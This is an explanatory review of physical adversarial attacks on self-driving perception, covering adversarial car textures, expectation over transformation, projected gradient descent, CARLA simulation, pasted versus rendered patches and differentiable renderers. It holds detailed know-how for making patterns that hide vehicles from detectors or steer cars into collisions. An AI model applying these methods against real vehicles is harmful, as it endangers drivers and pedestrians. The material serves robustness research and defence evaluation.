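# Physical adversarial attacks on driving perception optimised through photorealistic simulators and differentiable renderers

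## Physical attacks on driving perception and the use of simulators

A physical adversarial attack on driving perception changes an object in the world, or its counterpart in a simulator, so that a vehicle's vision model misses it or mistakes it for something else. The attack does not edit the camera's image file. One family of these attacks uses an adversarial texture, which is a surface pattern for a car, bus or stop sign that a program computes from the vision model's error. The program renders the object with a trial pattern, runs the model on the image, calculates how each colour in the pattern affects the model's output, adjusts the colours accordingly and repeats the process.

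The step that works out each colour's effect needs a gradient, which lists how much the model's error would change if each colour value in the pattern rose slightly. A photorealistic simulator uses a game engine to render realistic streets and weather but supplies no gradients. A differentiable renderer makes an image from a 3D scene and can compute how each pixel would change if the scene changed, but it usually comes without traffic or weather. Much of the field's technical work goes into combining a simulator's realism with a renderer's gradients in one optimisation loop.

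### What a detector outputs, and how researchers score it

An object detector takes one image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name ("car", "stop sign") and a confidence between 0 and 1. To score that list, a researcher needs the true box around each object. The researcher then compares predicted and true boxes using intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, their IoU is 0.5.

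*A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) gives the usual definitions. A predicted box is a true positive if its IoU exceeds a chosen threshold and a false positive if it does not. A false negative is a real object that the detector misses. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Average precision (AP) brings in the confidences. As *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out, one ranks the boxes from most to least confident, plots precision against recall while going down the list, and takes the area under the curve. The mean of AP over all classes $C$ is mAP, and mAP@50 is the version with an IoU threshold of 0.5:

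$$\text{mAP@50}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}AP_c^{\,\text{IoU}=0.5}$$

With a single target class, as in most attack experiments, mAP@50 equals that class's AP. Suppose ten frames show one car each. With plain paint, the detector boxes the car correctly in nine frames and makes no false boxes, so the score is about 0.9. With an adversarial texture, it boxes the car correctly in only three, and the score drops to about 0.3. If the detector also put one very confident "car" box on a bush, the score would fall to roughly 0.23 with the usual smoothing of the curve, even though the car would be no harder to detect. Because mAP@50 mixes missed objects with false alarms, a low value alone does not prove that the detector missed an object.

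Attack success rate, the fraction of frames in which the detector no longer finds the target, is a cruder measure. It is 70% in the ten frames above, but the detector missed the car in one of those frames even without an attack. In *ALLUDE*, which presents a system that joins a game engine to a differentiable renderer, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) object that the measure assumes perfect benign detection (detection of the same object in the same conditions without the adversarial texture). In 14 of their 100 sampled set-ups, the detector could not find the object even without that texture.

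They report mAP@50 instead. This alone does not solve the problem, because a score of 0.3 in heavy fog means little without the score for plain paint in the same fog.

### From altered pixels to altered objects

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) describes an adversarial example as an input that resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. Modifying a trained model's inputs in this way is called an evasion attack. In the classic laboratory version, the attacker edits the pixels of a digital image. The attacker knows which image the model will receive and can compute a new change for each one.

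An attacker who paints a bus has neither advantage. The paint is fixed once applied, but distance, viewing angle, sunlight, rain and camera noise all change the image that reaches the model. The same pattern has to work when the bus is small and shaded and, three seconds later, when it fills half the frame in full light.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) showed that a fixed pattern can fool an image classifier from many viewpoints. Earlier findings they cite had given reason to doubt this, because standard adversarial examples often stopped working after minor shifts of angle or lighting. They computed adversarial textures for two small objects, a turtle and a baseball, and 3D-printed them. Across 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of cases and gave another wrong label in 16%. It labelled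 the baseball an espresso in 59% and gave another wrong label in 31%. Without the adversarial textures, it labelled the same objects correctly every time.

These are old results on an old classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole image and draws no boxes. They show that one fixed surface can mislead a model from many sides, but they don't show how well a car-sized object would work against a detector on a street.

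### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker controls, knows and wants. Results from two papers are comparable only if their threat models match, which they often don't.

In these attacks, the attacker controls only the appearance of a surface and has no access to the training data, the model's weights or the image on its way from the camera. The size of the surface varies widely. In the *ALLUDE* experiments, Phute and colleagues let the pattern cover most objects entirely but confined it to the face of the stop sign and to the pedestrian's clothing. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *RenderBender*, a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, that covering a large surface is expensive, so some attackers use only a sticker on part of an object, such as a car door. Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) used a simpler method in *Attacking Vision-based Perception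 in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, painting black lines on a simulated road.

NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including training data and architecture. A gradient-based attack requires somewhat less, since the attacker only needs a working copy of the model, including its weights, to compute gradients. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read the predictions. A grey-box attacker has knowledge between these two levels.

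An attacker without access to the victim model can also try transfer, which means optimising the texture against a model they do have and hoping it also works on the victim. An outsider attacking a commercial driving system would probably depend on transfer, since carmakers rarely publish their weights. White-box tests measure the worst case, which is the reason NIST gives for studying white-box attacks, but they do not show how far a texture tuned on a public detector would affect a carmaker's private one.

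The attacks also differ in their aims. Among 24 attack papers, Hull and colleagues counted 18 that tried to cause a wrong class prediction, 17 that tried to cause some form of misdetection, such as a missing box, a misplaced box or a box on empty background, and ten that tried to lower the model's confidence. These counts overlap because many papers have several aims. Only one paper tried to make a model misjudge depth, and only one targeted motion. Evidence about depth errors is therefore thin, even though a truck that seems twice as far away as it is could be as dangerous as one the system fails to see. Boloor and colleagues object more broadly that most attack studies measure prediction errors without checking whether the car crashes.

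### Textures and UV maps

In 3D graphics, an object consists of a mesh, which is a shell of small flat faces, and one or more textures, which are flat images that give the shell its colours. A UV map specifies which point of the image lies on which point of the shell. U and V are the horizontal and vertical coordinates on the image.

The label on a soup tin, for example, is a flat rectangle when peeled off. U runs from 0 at its left edge to 1 at its right edge, and V runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. When the label is wrapped round the tin, the left and right edges meet at the back, and the point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway up the front. A red dot printed at that point appears in the same place on the tin from every angle that shows the front, with whatever shade or glare falls there. A car's surface is mapped the same way, except that the doors, the bonnet and the roof each have their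 own patch of the flat image.

An adversarial texture is such a flat image, so changing one of its points changes the same spot on the object in every view. This keeps the optimisation to one fixed pattern. Each texture is also designed for a particular UV map. In CARLA, the driving simulator used in most of this research, the left and right sides of the Audi e-tron model share one mirrored patch of texture, but several published attack textures expect a separate patch for each side. Phute and colleagues had to rebuild the car's UV map before comparing those textures in *ALLUDE*, because the original map would have scrambled or mirrored the patterns.

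### The optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the texture and $x_0$ for the original paint. Let $t$ be one set of conditions (camera position, distance, light, weather) drawn from a range $T$, let $R(x,t)$ be the image of the textured object under those conditions, and let $f$ be the detector. The loss $L$ is a number that gets smaller as the detector's output gets closer to $y$, the outcome that the attacker wants. The attacker then looks for

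$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x\in B_\epsilon(x_0)}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(R(x,t)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker searches for the permitted texture with the lowest average loss over the sampled conditions. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation (EoT). Their version maximises the average log-probability of the attacker's chosen class, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. It also uses a penalty for visible colour difference, where the formula above has a fixed set $B_\epsilon(x_0)$ of permitted textures.

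The program cannot compute that average exactly, so it estimates it from a few renderings at each step. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 for their 3D objects and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step because new poses were slow to compute. Across 200 textures for simulated 3D objects, the classifier gave the attacker's label in an average of 83.4% of random poses, compared with 96.4% for flat images under simpler distortions. Some of the 3D textures did much worse than their average.

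The attack's success depends heavily on $T$, the attacker's guess about the conditions the object will meet. Athalye and colleagues concede that nobody could capture the true distribution without modelling all of the physics, so they approximated it by sampling camera noise, lighting changes and the printer's colour errors. They found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the texture. An attacker who optimises from one camera position has an easier problem but little reason to expect the attack to work from another.

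The standard way to search for $x^{*}$ is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x_0)}\big(x_k-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g_k)\big)$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient of the averaged loss with respect to the texture. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component, so every colour value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back within that limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes the rule with a plus sign because its attacker raises the loss on the true label instead of lowering the loss on a desired one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made PGD the benchmark, arguing that machine learning optimises nearly everything with gradients, so PGD can fairly represent all gradient-based attacks.

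For the 100 sampled set-ups in *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues set the budget $\epsilon$ to 128 and the step size to 16, on the scale of 0 to 255 that image files use for each colour channel. A red value of 200 in the original paint could then change to any value from 72 to 255, and eight steps in one direction would use up the budget.

A budget of 255 out of 255 lets the attacker change any colour to any other, and so repaint the object completely. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, ran PGD against DETR, a widely used detector, at several budgets. Relative to a score of 100 for the untouched objects, mAP fell to 45.3 at a budget of 50, 29.5 at 200 and 14.3 at 255. They liken the drop to those common in unbounded attacks. A texture made with the full budget does not resemble ordinary paint, so it no longer fits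 the part of the NIST description about similarity to the original. People will notice it, so the experiment tests only whether the detector still works.

### CARLA and Unreal Engine

Testing physical attacks on a real car means printing or painting a large surface, hiring a track and waiting for rain. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) presented their open-source driving simulator as a way around such obstacles. They argued that even one robotic car requires significant money and staff, and that some scenes, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage.

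CARLA is built on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. A server runs and renders the simulated world, while a Python client moves vehicles, places cameras and sets the conditions. The first release offered 18 combinations of light and weather and 16 vehicle models, and let users set each camera's position, direction and field of view. It also supplied the exact location and bounding box of every moving object, so researchers did not have to draw the true boxes by hand. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still used CARLA, in version 0.9.15, which runs on Unreal Engine 4 according to *CARJAN* (2025).

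Researchers can also work directly in Unreal Engine. For *ALLUDE*, Phute and colleagues moved CARLA's towns and objects to version 5.7 of the engine. They set the time of day by changing the angle, colour and strength of one light source. To make rain heavier, they increased the number and speed of the drops, thickened the fog and dimmed the light together. A camera can circle a parked car at 20 to 30 metres or pass over it along a fixed path.

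A simulator can repeat a scene more exactly than a test track can. A researcher can run the same path past the same car in the same fog twice, changing only the car's surface from plain paint to the adversarial texture, and so compare detection with and without the attack under identical conditions.

The drawback is that the engine outputs an image but no gradient. Its developers built it to draw frames fast, and it does not record the calculations a program would need to trace a pixel's colour back to a point on the texture. In the 2025 paper, Phute and colleagues list seven simulators and dataset tools built on Unreal Engine, including CARLA, none of which is differentiable.

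Estimating the gradient by changing each colour value in turn and rendering again would be too slow. A texture of 2,048 by 2,048 points with three colour channels has about 12.6 million values. At sixty frames a second, a single gradient for a single view would take more than two days, and PGD needs dozens of gradients over many views. Boloor and colleagues faced the same obstacle in CARLA, where one simulated drive took 20 to 40 seconds. They could manage without gradients because a few numbers, such as length, position and angle, describe a black line on a road, and a search method designed for slow experiments can optimise them. Such a method cannot handle millions of values, so anyone optimising a whole texture has to get the gradient from a program other than the engine.

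## Why patterns optimised outside the simulator lose effect inside it

Because the engine supplies no gradient, many researchers left it out of the optimisation. They rendered the street once, saved the frames and pasted the pattern onto them with software that does supply gradients. This method, called superimposition, is quick, but a pasted pattern looks different from one the engine draws on the object.

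### How superimposition works

*ALLUDE* (Phute et al.) describes the usual procedure. The researcher covers the target surface with a placeholder in a plain colour that stands out from the scene, such as green-screen green, and the engine renders the frames. A second program then locates the placeholder's corners in each frame, warps the flat pattern to fit them, and pastes it over the placeholder. If another car stood in front of the placeholder, the program uses data saved with the frame to find that car's pixels and puts them back on top.

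Every step after the rendering is simple arithmetic on pixels. If a colour value in the pattern rises by 0.1, the pixels it lands on rise by about the same amount, so a program can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the detector's error. PGD then works much as it does on an ordinary digital image, and the slow rendering engine has to run only once.

Stretching a pattern between four corners works only for a flat rectangle. The method therefore suits posters, screens and signs, but it cannot wrap a pattern round a car's bonnet.

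### Two faults in the pasted image

Phute and colleagues describe two faults. The first is that the program has to find the corners again in every frame, and an error of a couple of pixels can make the pattern look very different from one frame to the next.

Suppose a pattern of ten vertical stripes on a distant bus is 20 pixels wide in the image, so each stripe is two pixels wide. If the program places the pattern's left edge two pixels too far left, the stripes near that edge shift by a full stripe, and light ones land where dark ones belong. In the next frame, the error may go the other way. When the bus is close and the pattern is 200 pixels wide, the same error shifts those stripes by only a tenth of a stripe. Paint on a real bus doesn't shift between frames, so a test with this fault doesn't match the threat model.

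The second fault is that the scene's light, shadow and materials do not act on the pattern. A simple model of one pixel shows the effect. Let $x$ be the colour of a texel (one point of the texture) from 0 for black to 1 for white, $s$ the share of the light that reaches the surface, and $h$ the glare that a glossy surface adds:

$$p = s\,x + h$$

Pasting a pattern into an image sets $s=1$ and $h=0$ everywhere, so two neighbouring texels with values of 0.9 and 0.1 keep their contrast of 0.8. In shade that passes 30% of the light, they become 0.27 and 0.03, and the contrast drops to 0.24. If the paint is glossy and reflected sky adds 0.2 to both, the values become 0.47 and 0.23. The difference is still 0.24, but the lighter texel is now only about twice as bright as the darker one, instead of nine times as bright. A shadow that covers half the pattern also adds an edge that the attacker did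 not design.

The real calculation is more complicated, because coloured light needs a separate $s$ for red, green and blue, and the camera's processing changes the values again. But a detector responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, and pasting can make those differences wrong by a factor of three or more.

Pasting a pattern into frames without shading it also affects the optimisation. If raising a texel by 0.1 raises its pixel by only 0.03 in a shaded frame, that frame should count for less when the program averages gradients over many frames. Pasting treats every frame as fully lit, so the program may use much of the allowed colour change on views in which the pattern will hardly show.

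### A pasted score can be too high or too low

An attacker who optimises a pasted pattern may find that it fails once the engine renders it on the object. A tester who scores pasted patterns may overestimate the attack's effect in the scene, which would make any defence under test look worse than it is. But a defence that detects unnaturally bright rectangles could look better than it is, because pasted rectangles would be easier to spot than shaded ones.

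Serious evaluations have used pasted patterns. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) reused a CARLA test from GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on defending AI systems against deception. They note that the GARD version scored only digitally pasted patches.

In a small experiment with paper printouts, they measured errors in both directions. They altered six photographs to fool an image classifier, changing no colour value by more than 4 on a 0–255 scale, then printed the results and photographed the prints with a phone. When they ran PGD on the image files alone, the classifier got none of the six files right but three of the six photographed prints. When they included the printer and camera in the optimisation, it got none of the prints right but three of the files. Testing only the files would therefore have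 overstated the first attack's effect on prints and understated the second's. Six images are very few, and the distortion came from a printer and camera rather than a game engine, but each attack was less effective on the kind of image it had not been optimised for.

### Searching without a gradient

An alternative to pasting is to render every candidate pattern in the engine and optimise without gradients. Boloor and colleagues did this in 2019 with black lines on the road. They modified CARLA to place a flat canvas of 200 by 200 pixels on chosen stretches of road and load a new image file onto it while the simulator ran. The engine rendered the lines as part of the scene, so the driving network received images of them from each position along its route.

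Boloor and colleagues began with a grid search, which tries every combination of settings at fixed intervals. Two lines that move and turn independently have only four parameters, but a grid over them needs 12,960 drives. They estimated this at around 45 days for one driving scenario, although the drive times they report add up to only three to six days.

They therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model takes little compute to run, and it predicts the score of untried patterns and the uncertainty of each prediction. The method then tests the pattern with the highest expected improvement. They first fitted the model to 400 random drives, then used it to choose the patterns for 600 more.

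The results depended heavily on what the search maximised. When it maximised the total steering in one direction, 9.5% of the 600 drives through a right turn ended in a collision. When it maximised the absolute difference from normal steering, 95.2% did. On a straight road, the second objective led to collisions in only 7.5% of drives, though the car entered the opposite lane in 77.3%. These percentages cover the patterns that the search tried as it moved towards harmful ones, so they do not measure how a randomly placed black line would affect the car.

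Boloor and colleagues also looked for lines that would send the car down a different road at a junction without a crash or lane violation. The success rate ranged from zero, for making a car turn left when it should have gone straight, to 25.9%, for keeping a car straight when it should have turned right.

In *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), Wu and colleagues applied a gradient-free search to whole vehicles. To limit the number of values to search, they used a process called Enlarge-and-Repeat, which covers the vehicle with a repeating mosaic of coarse blocks. A mosaic of 16 by 16 blocks has 768 colour values, while a full texture has millions. Their discrete search needed neither the detector's weights nor a differentiable renderer, so it matches a realistic attacker better than a white-box method does. The pattern can also cover a curved body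 because the engine does the rendering. However, the same coarse tile covers the door, roof and bonnet, so the search cannot give each part of the car the design that works best there.

### Imitating the part that has no gradient

In *CAMOU*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulation engine and the detector with a neural network trained to imitate both. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), they worked in Unreal Engine 4, which let them vary the vehicle model, the camera, the surroundings and the resolution of the camouflage. They attacked two detectors, Mask R-CNN and YOLOv3.

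The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method. Zhang and colleagues rendered vehicles with various camouflage patterns and recorded the detector's confidence for each vehicle. They then trained a second network, the clone, to predict that score from inputs that include the pattern and the background. The clone is differentiable, so they could use EoT to search for a pattern with a low predicted score. They rendered the new pattern in the engine, ran the real detector on it, added the result to the clone's training data and repeated the process.

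Repeating the training and search matters because the search moves towards patterns unlike any in the clone's training data, where the clone's predictions are least reliable. The clone may predict that a pattern will work when it has no effect on the detector. Rendering each new pattern exposes such mistakes, and the next round of training can correct them.

With this method, the engine's light and shadow influence the result because every training score comes from a fully rendered image, and the vehicle can have any shape. But the attacker has only an estimated gradient. The clone also predicts a single number rather than an image, so researchers cannot check its output for errors in shadows or omission of the car's far side. Since 2022, several groups have instead trained networks to reproduce the rendered image, which researchers can inspect for these errors.

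Zhang and colleagues reported in *CAMOU* that their camouflage hid the vehicle in many test cases and also worked in other environments, on other vehicles and against other detectors.

A year later, in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving with Fast and Differentiable Image Compositing*, Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) again studied patterns painted on the road, this time using gradients to optimise them. They measured how the simulator would show coloured rectangles before pasting them onto recorded video. Each rectangle had four parameters for shape and three for colour, so the largest pattern, with five rectangles, had 35.

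For every frame they estimated a homography, a formula that links each point of a flat surface seen from above to its place in the camera image. They estimated it from 60 marked points that they rendered on the road, where a pasted patch relies on four corners. They also painted the whole canvas in 22 colours, one after another, and recorded how each looked through the simulated camera. From this they fitted a linear rule that turns a paint colour $x_k$ into the colour on screen, $Cx_k+b$. The composited frame is then

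$$I(n)=\Big(1-\sum_k V_k(n)\Big)\,\tilde I(n)+\sum_k V_k(n)\,\big(C x_k+b\big)$$

where $\tilde I(n)$ is the recorded colour at pixel $n$ and $V_k(n)$ is the share of that pixel which rectangle $k$ visibly covers. The term $Cx_k+b$ does the same job as $s\,x+h$ in the shaded-paint example, so this form of pasting does allow for the light. It allows for it only on average, because Yang and colleagues used one rule for all frames and all parts of the road. A tree's shadow across half a rectangle would have no effect in the composited image.

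Another difficulty is that if the pattern works, the car leaves the recorded path and its camera captures different frames. To account for this, Yang and colleagues recorded three drives, one normal and two with small added steering errors, and optimised over all of them. For patterns of five rectangles, this raised the average penalty for driving offences from 4.17 to 6.65 points. On their scale, a lane violation adds 2 points, a collision with another vehicle 6 and a collision with a pedestrian 9.

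The whole procedure took 61 simulator runs per scenario and at most 2.5 hours, while Bayesian optimisation took 1,000 runs and between 7 and 25 hours. The gradient method was also stronger across 40 scenarios, and its lead grew with the number of rectangles. It averaged 5.20 penalty points against 4.30 with one rectangle, and 6.65 against 4.73 with five. Bayesian optimisation gained little from the extra rectangles, which suggests that it could not search the larger space well.

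Patterns optimised for a clear noon lost some effect in other weather, though with five rectangles they still averaged 5.26 points in rain and 4.37 at sunset. All these scores are from drives in CARLA with the pattern rendered on the road, so an error in the compositing would have weakened the attack without inflating its score. Yang and colleagues' method does not model light that varies across the pattern, or curved surfaces, since a homography holds only for flat ones.

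### Borrowing a gradient from a simpler renderer

Xu and colleagues rendered the patch in CARLA at each step and ran the detector on that image, so they measured the error on the simulator's actual output. They approximated only the gradient. Because CARLA cannot supply one, they computed it as if a much simpler, differentiable renderer had made the image. This approximation is called a surrogate gradient.

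Write $c(x)$ for the engine's image of the patch $x$, and $r(x)$ for the same patch simply stretched into position. The program computes

$$g(x)=r(x)+\operatorname{sg}\big[c(x)-r(x)\big]$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$, for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant. The two $r(x)$ terms cancel, so the value of $g(x)$ is exactly the engine's image. The gradient comes from the first $r(x)$ alone.

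In shade that passes 30% of the light, a pixel changes by 0.3 times as much as its texel, but the stand-in uses a factor of 1. This gets the size of the change wrong but the direction right, and Xu and colleagues point out that PGD uses only the direction. Their argument holds when a texel affects one pixel. When a texel affects several pixels, some sunlit and some shaded, the stand-in weights them incorrectly, and the summed gradient can have the wrong sign.

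The two renderers also have to place the patch on the same pixels. Xu and colleagues suspect that imperfect cropping of their photographs made the printout attack less effective by misaligning the patch.

For the simulator experiment, Xu and colleagues rebuilt 20 scenes from the GARD test, each with a rectangular screen on which the attacker could show any image. The target was Faster R-CNN, an older detector, in a version trained on CARLA images to find vehicles and pedestrians. The patch was meant to disrupt detection of the vehicles and people in view, and did not have to hide the screen itself. They scored every image as CARLA rendered it, using AP50 (mAP@50 as a percentage).

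| Image on the screen | Surrogate gradient | AP50 | False boxes on background | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green | none needed | 44.74% | 10 | 302 |
| Unaltered painting | none needed | 43.29% | 15 | 306 |
| Attack with no limit on colour change | no | 38.73% | 16 | 314 |
| Painting changed by at most 2 out of 255 | yes | 33.20% | 44 | 342 |
| Painting changed by at most 8 out of 255 | yes | 4.22% | 110 | 436 |
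| Attack with no limit on colour change | yes | 0.00% | 157 | 476 |

An attacker who could choose any colours but lacked the surrogate gradient did less damage than one who had the gradient but could change each colour by at most 2 out of 255. The detector was already weak, though, and missed 302 objects with a plain green screen in view. Xu and colleagues attribute its score of zero to confident false boxes that outranked the correct ones it still produced.

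Xu and colleagues used only flat rectangles, although they suggest that a renderer for 3D meshes could extend the method to camouflage on solid objects. They also name EoT as a next step, so their results provide little evidence about patches that must work from many viewpoints.

### Which claims rest on measurements

In their 2025 paper introducing the UNDREAM framework, Phute and colleagues make the general claim that patterns optimised outside a simulator fail inside it. They illustrate this with a picture of a patch that stops working once the engine renders it, but give no table comparing pasted and rendered patches. Instead, they cite earlier work, chiefly that of Xu and colleagues.

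The support from Xu and colleagues rests on the two attacks in the table without a colour limit. Both used the same optimiser, step size and 500 steps, but the patch optimised outside the simulator left AP50 at 38.73%, while the one optimised through it brought AP50 to zero. This is good evidence for keeping the engine in the loop when the patch is flat. It does not show how much effect the first patch lost in the simulator, because Xu and colleagues do not report its AP50 when pasted. A pasted AP50 near zero would mean that rendering destroyed the attack, while one around 30% would mean that the patch was already weak before rendering.

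Phute and colleagues also cite tests by Nesti and colleagues on models that label every pixel of a road scene. According to the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), patches made with EoT were more robust than ordinary ones, both in CARLA and in the real world, and the models were not easy to corrupt. This compares two ways of optimising a patch and does not isolate the effect of pasting.

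*ALLUDE* claims more specifically that shifting corners lead testers to overestimate attacks and underestimate defences, and its evidence is again a picture. The direction of this error is uncertain, because a pattern that jumps by a stripe between frames could lose effect as easily as gain it. The missing shadows are a more convincing reason to expect overestimates. Phute and colleagues later rendered the published CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA textures in Unreal Engine, but they varied the weather and the camera's path and did not compare rendering with pasting.

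*REAP* (2022) is a benchmark of over 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs. It still pastes patches onto images, but more realistically than simpler digital tests do, because it corrects each patch for the sign's angle and lighting. Its developers found that success in the simpler tests did not predict success on REAP, and concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than earlier work implied.

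*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared pasted patches with photographs of real ones in seven scenes. Overall, the success rates of the pasted patches agreed with those of the physical ones to 93.54%, compared with 99.30% for patches placed in a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The average error was small, but the errors were concentrated in close views at a steep angle, where the pasted patches sometimes had a high success rate even though the physical patch almost never worked. A car's camera views the side of a parked vehicle from such angles when the car passes it.

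## How a detector's error is carried back to an object's surface

Pasted patterns are inaccurate where the surface curves or the light varies, because the program that computes the gradient models neither curvature nor lighting. A differentiable renderer computes the image from the object's mesh, its texture and UV map, the lights and the camera. The reliability of its gradient depends on how much of the light's path it models.

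### The rendering equation

The rendering equation, which James Kajiya published in 1986, describes the light that leaves a point on a surface. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, use it as the starting point for a differentiable renderer of their own. With $q$ for the point and $n$ for the direction the surface faces there, it reads

$$u_o(q,\omega_o)=u_e(q,\omega_o)+\int_{\Omega} f_r(q,\omega_i,\omega_o)\,u_i(q,\omega_i)\,(\omega_i\cdot n)\,d\omega_i$$

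The left side is the light that leaves $q$ in the direction $\omega_o$, for example towards a camera. $u_e$ is the light that the surface emits, which is zero for paint but not for a headlamp. The integral adds the light reflected from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface. For each direction, it multiplies the arriving light $u_i$ by $f_r$, the share that the material reflects towards $\omega_o$, and by $\omega_i\cdot n$, which shrinks as the light strikes at a more glancing angle. Matt paint scatters light equally in all directions, while gloss paint reflects much of it in the mirror direction.

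The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point usually comes from another, so the light at each point depends on the light at others. For example, sunlight bounces off a wet road onto a car door, and some of it bounces back to the road. The term for incoming light also accounts for shadows, because where a tree blocks the sun, the light from that direction comes only from the leaves.

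For matt paint, $f_r$ is constant, so it moves outside the integral. The light that reaches the camera is then the paint's colour $x$ times the total light arriving at the surface, $s$. Gloss adds a reflection $h$ that does not depend on the paint's colour. This gives the formula from the shaded-paint example, $p=s\,x+h$. The pixel $p$ is linear in $x$, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is $s$. The texture derivative that Liu and colleagues obtain also contains only the lighting term.

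Real images are only approximately linear. If the road returns 5% of the light that the door sends it, the pixel gains an extra term, $0.05\,s\,x^2$, and at a mid-grey $x=0.5$ the true derivative is 5% larger than $s$. Overexposure has a larger effect, because more light cannot brighten a pixel that is already fully white, so the derivative drops to zero.

### From the loss to one texel

A texel affects the loss in three steps. Its value helps to set the colour of a point on the surface, the light turns that colour into a pixel, and the detector turns the pixels into the boxes that the loss scores. The chain rule multiplies the three rates of change and adds up the products over all pixels $j$:

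$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k}=\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j}\cdot\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial c_j}\cdot\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_k}=\sum_j d_j\,s_j\,w_{jk}$$

Here $c_j$ is the paint colour at the surface point visible in pixel $j$. The first factor, $d_j$, is how much the loss changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter. Deep-learning software computes it for all pixels at once by backpropagation, which runs the detector forwards and then works back through its layers. The second factor, $s_j$, is the light on the surface. The third, $w_{jk}$, is texel $k$'s share in the colour of the point. A surface point rarely falls on the centre of a texel, so renderers commonly blend the four nearest texels. If the point lies a quarter of the way from the centre of one texel to the centre of its neighbour in the same row, the first texel has a weight of 0.75 and the neighbour 0.25.

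One backward pass through the detector and the renderer computes the derivative of the detector's error with respect to every value in the texture, so the values need not be changed one at a time.

Texels that the camera cannot see have a weight of zero in every pixel, so they get no gradient. When Phute and colleagues optimised a pattern on a sphere, only the part in view changed significantly. Texels in view can also get no gradient when the object is far away. If 100 texels on a distant bus fall within one pixel, a renderer that blends only four of them gives the other 96 no gradient from that frame. To make a pattern work from all sides, an attacker therefore has to sample views from all sides, with enough of them at close range.

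### One texel in sun and in shade

In this example, the red value of a single texel was 200 in the original paint and has reached 248 after three upward steps of 16. The budget is 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The texel fills exactly one pixel in each of two frames, one in full sun and one in shade that passes 30% of the light. The detector's sensitivities below are invented.

| Frame | Sensitivity $d$ | Light $s$ | Gradient $d\cdot s$ | Gradient if $s$ is taken as 1 |
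|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | −0.4 | 1.0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Shade | +0.8 | 0.3 | +0.24 | +0.80 |
| Average | | | −0.08 | +0.20 |

The average gradient is −0.08, so brightening the texel lowers the loss, as the attacker wants. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and raises the value by one full step, from 248 to 264. The budget allows values up to 328, but the colour scale ends at 255, so the projection sets the value to 255.

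The last column corresponds to the surrogate gradient of Xu and colleagues, which leaves out the shading. Its average is positive, so PGD would lower the value to 232 and weaken the attack. When the gradients from the two frames nearly cancel, as they do here, even a modest error in the light can reverse the step. If both gradients have the same sign, leaving out the shading does not change PGD's step.

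### Why shape is harder than colour

Many renderers use rasterisation, which projects each triangle of the mesh onto the image and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle covering its centre. Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) explain in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* why this blocks the gradient for shape. Suppose a white car of brightness 0.9 stands in front of a dark road of brightness 0.2, and the car's edge is half a pixel from the centre of a road pixel. If the edge moves a tenth of a pixel towards that centre, the road pixel stays at 0.2. If it moves half a pixel, the value jumps to 0.9. The derivative is zero before the jump and undefined at it, so the optimiser gets no useful gradient even when moving the edge would help.

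An ordinary renderer is differentiable almost everywhere, as *GenDR* (2022) notes, but its gradients may be useless.

Paint does not have this problem because, with the mesh and camera fixed, changing the door's colour never changes which triangle a pixel shows. Even a simple renderer can give the exact texture gradient for the image it draws, and the remaining errors come from light it does not model.

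### Rasterisers with approximate edges

Kato and colleagues left the rendered image unchanged and replaced only the gradient at edges. Their program, Neural Mesh Renderer, computes a surrogate gradient as if the pixel changed steadily while the edge approached. In the example above, a change of 0.7 over half a pixel gives a gradient of 1.4 per pixel of movement. The program passes this value back only if moving the triangle's corner would change the pixel in the direction that lowers the loss.

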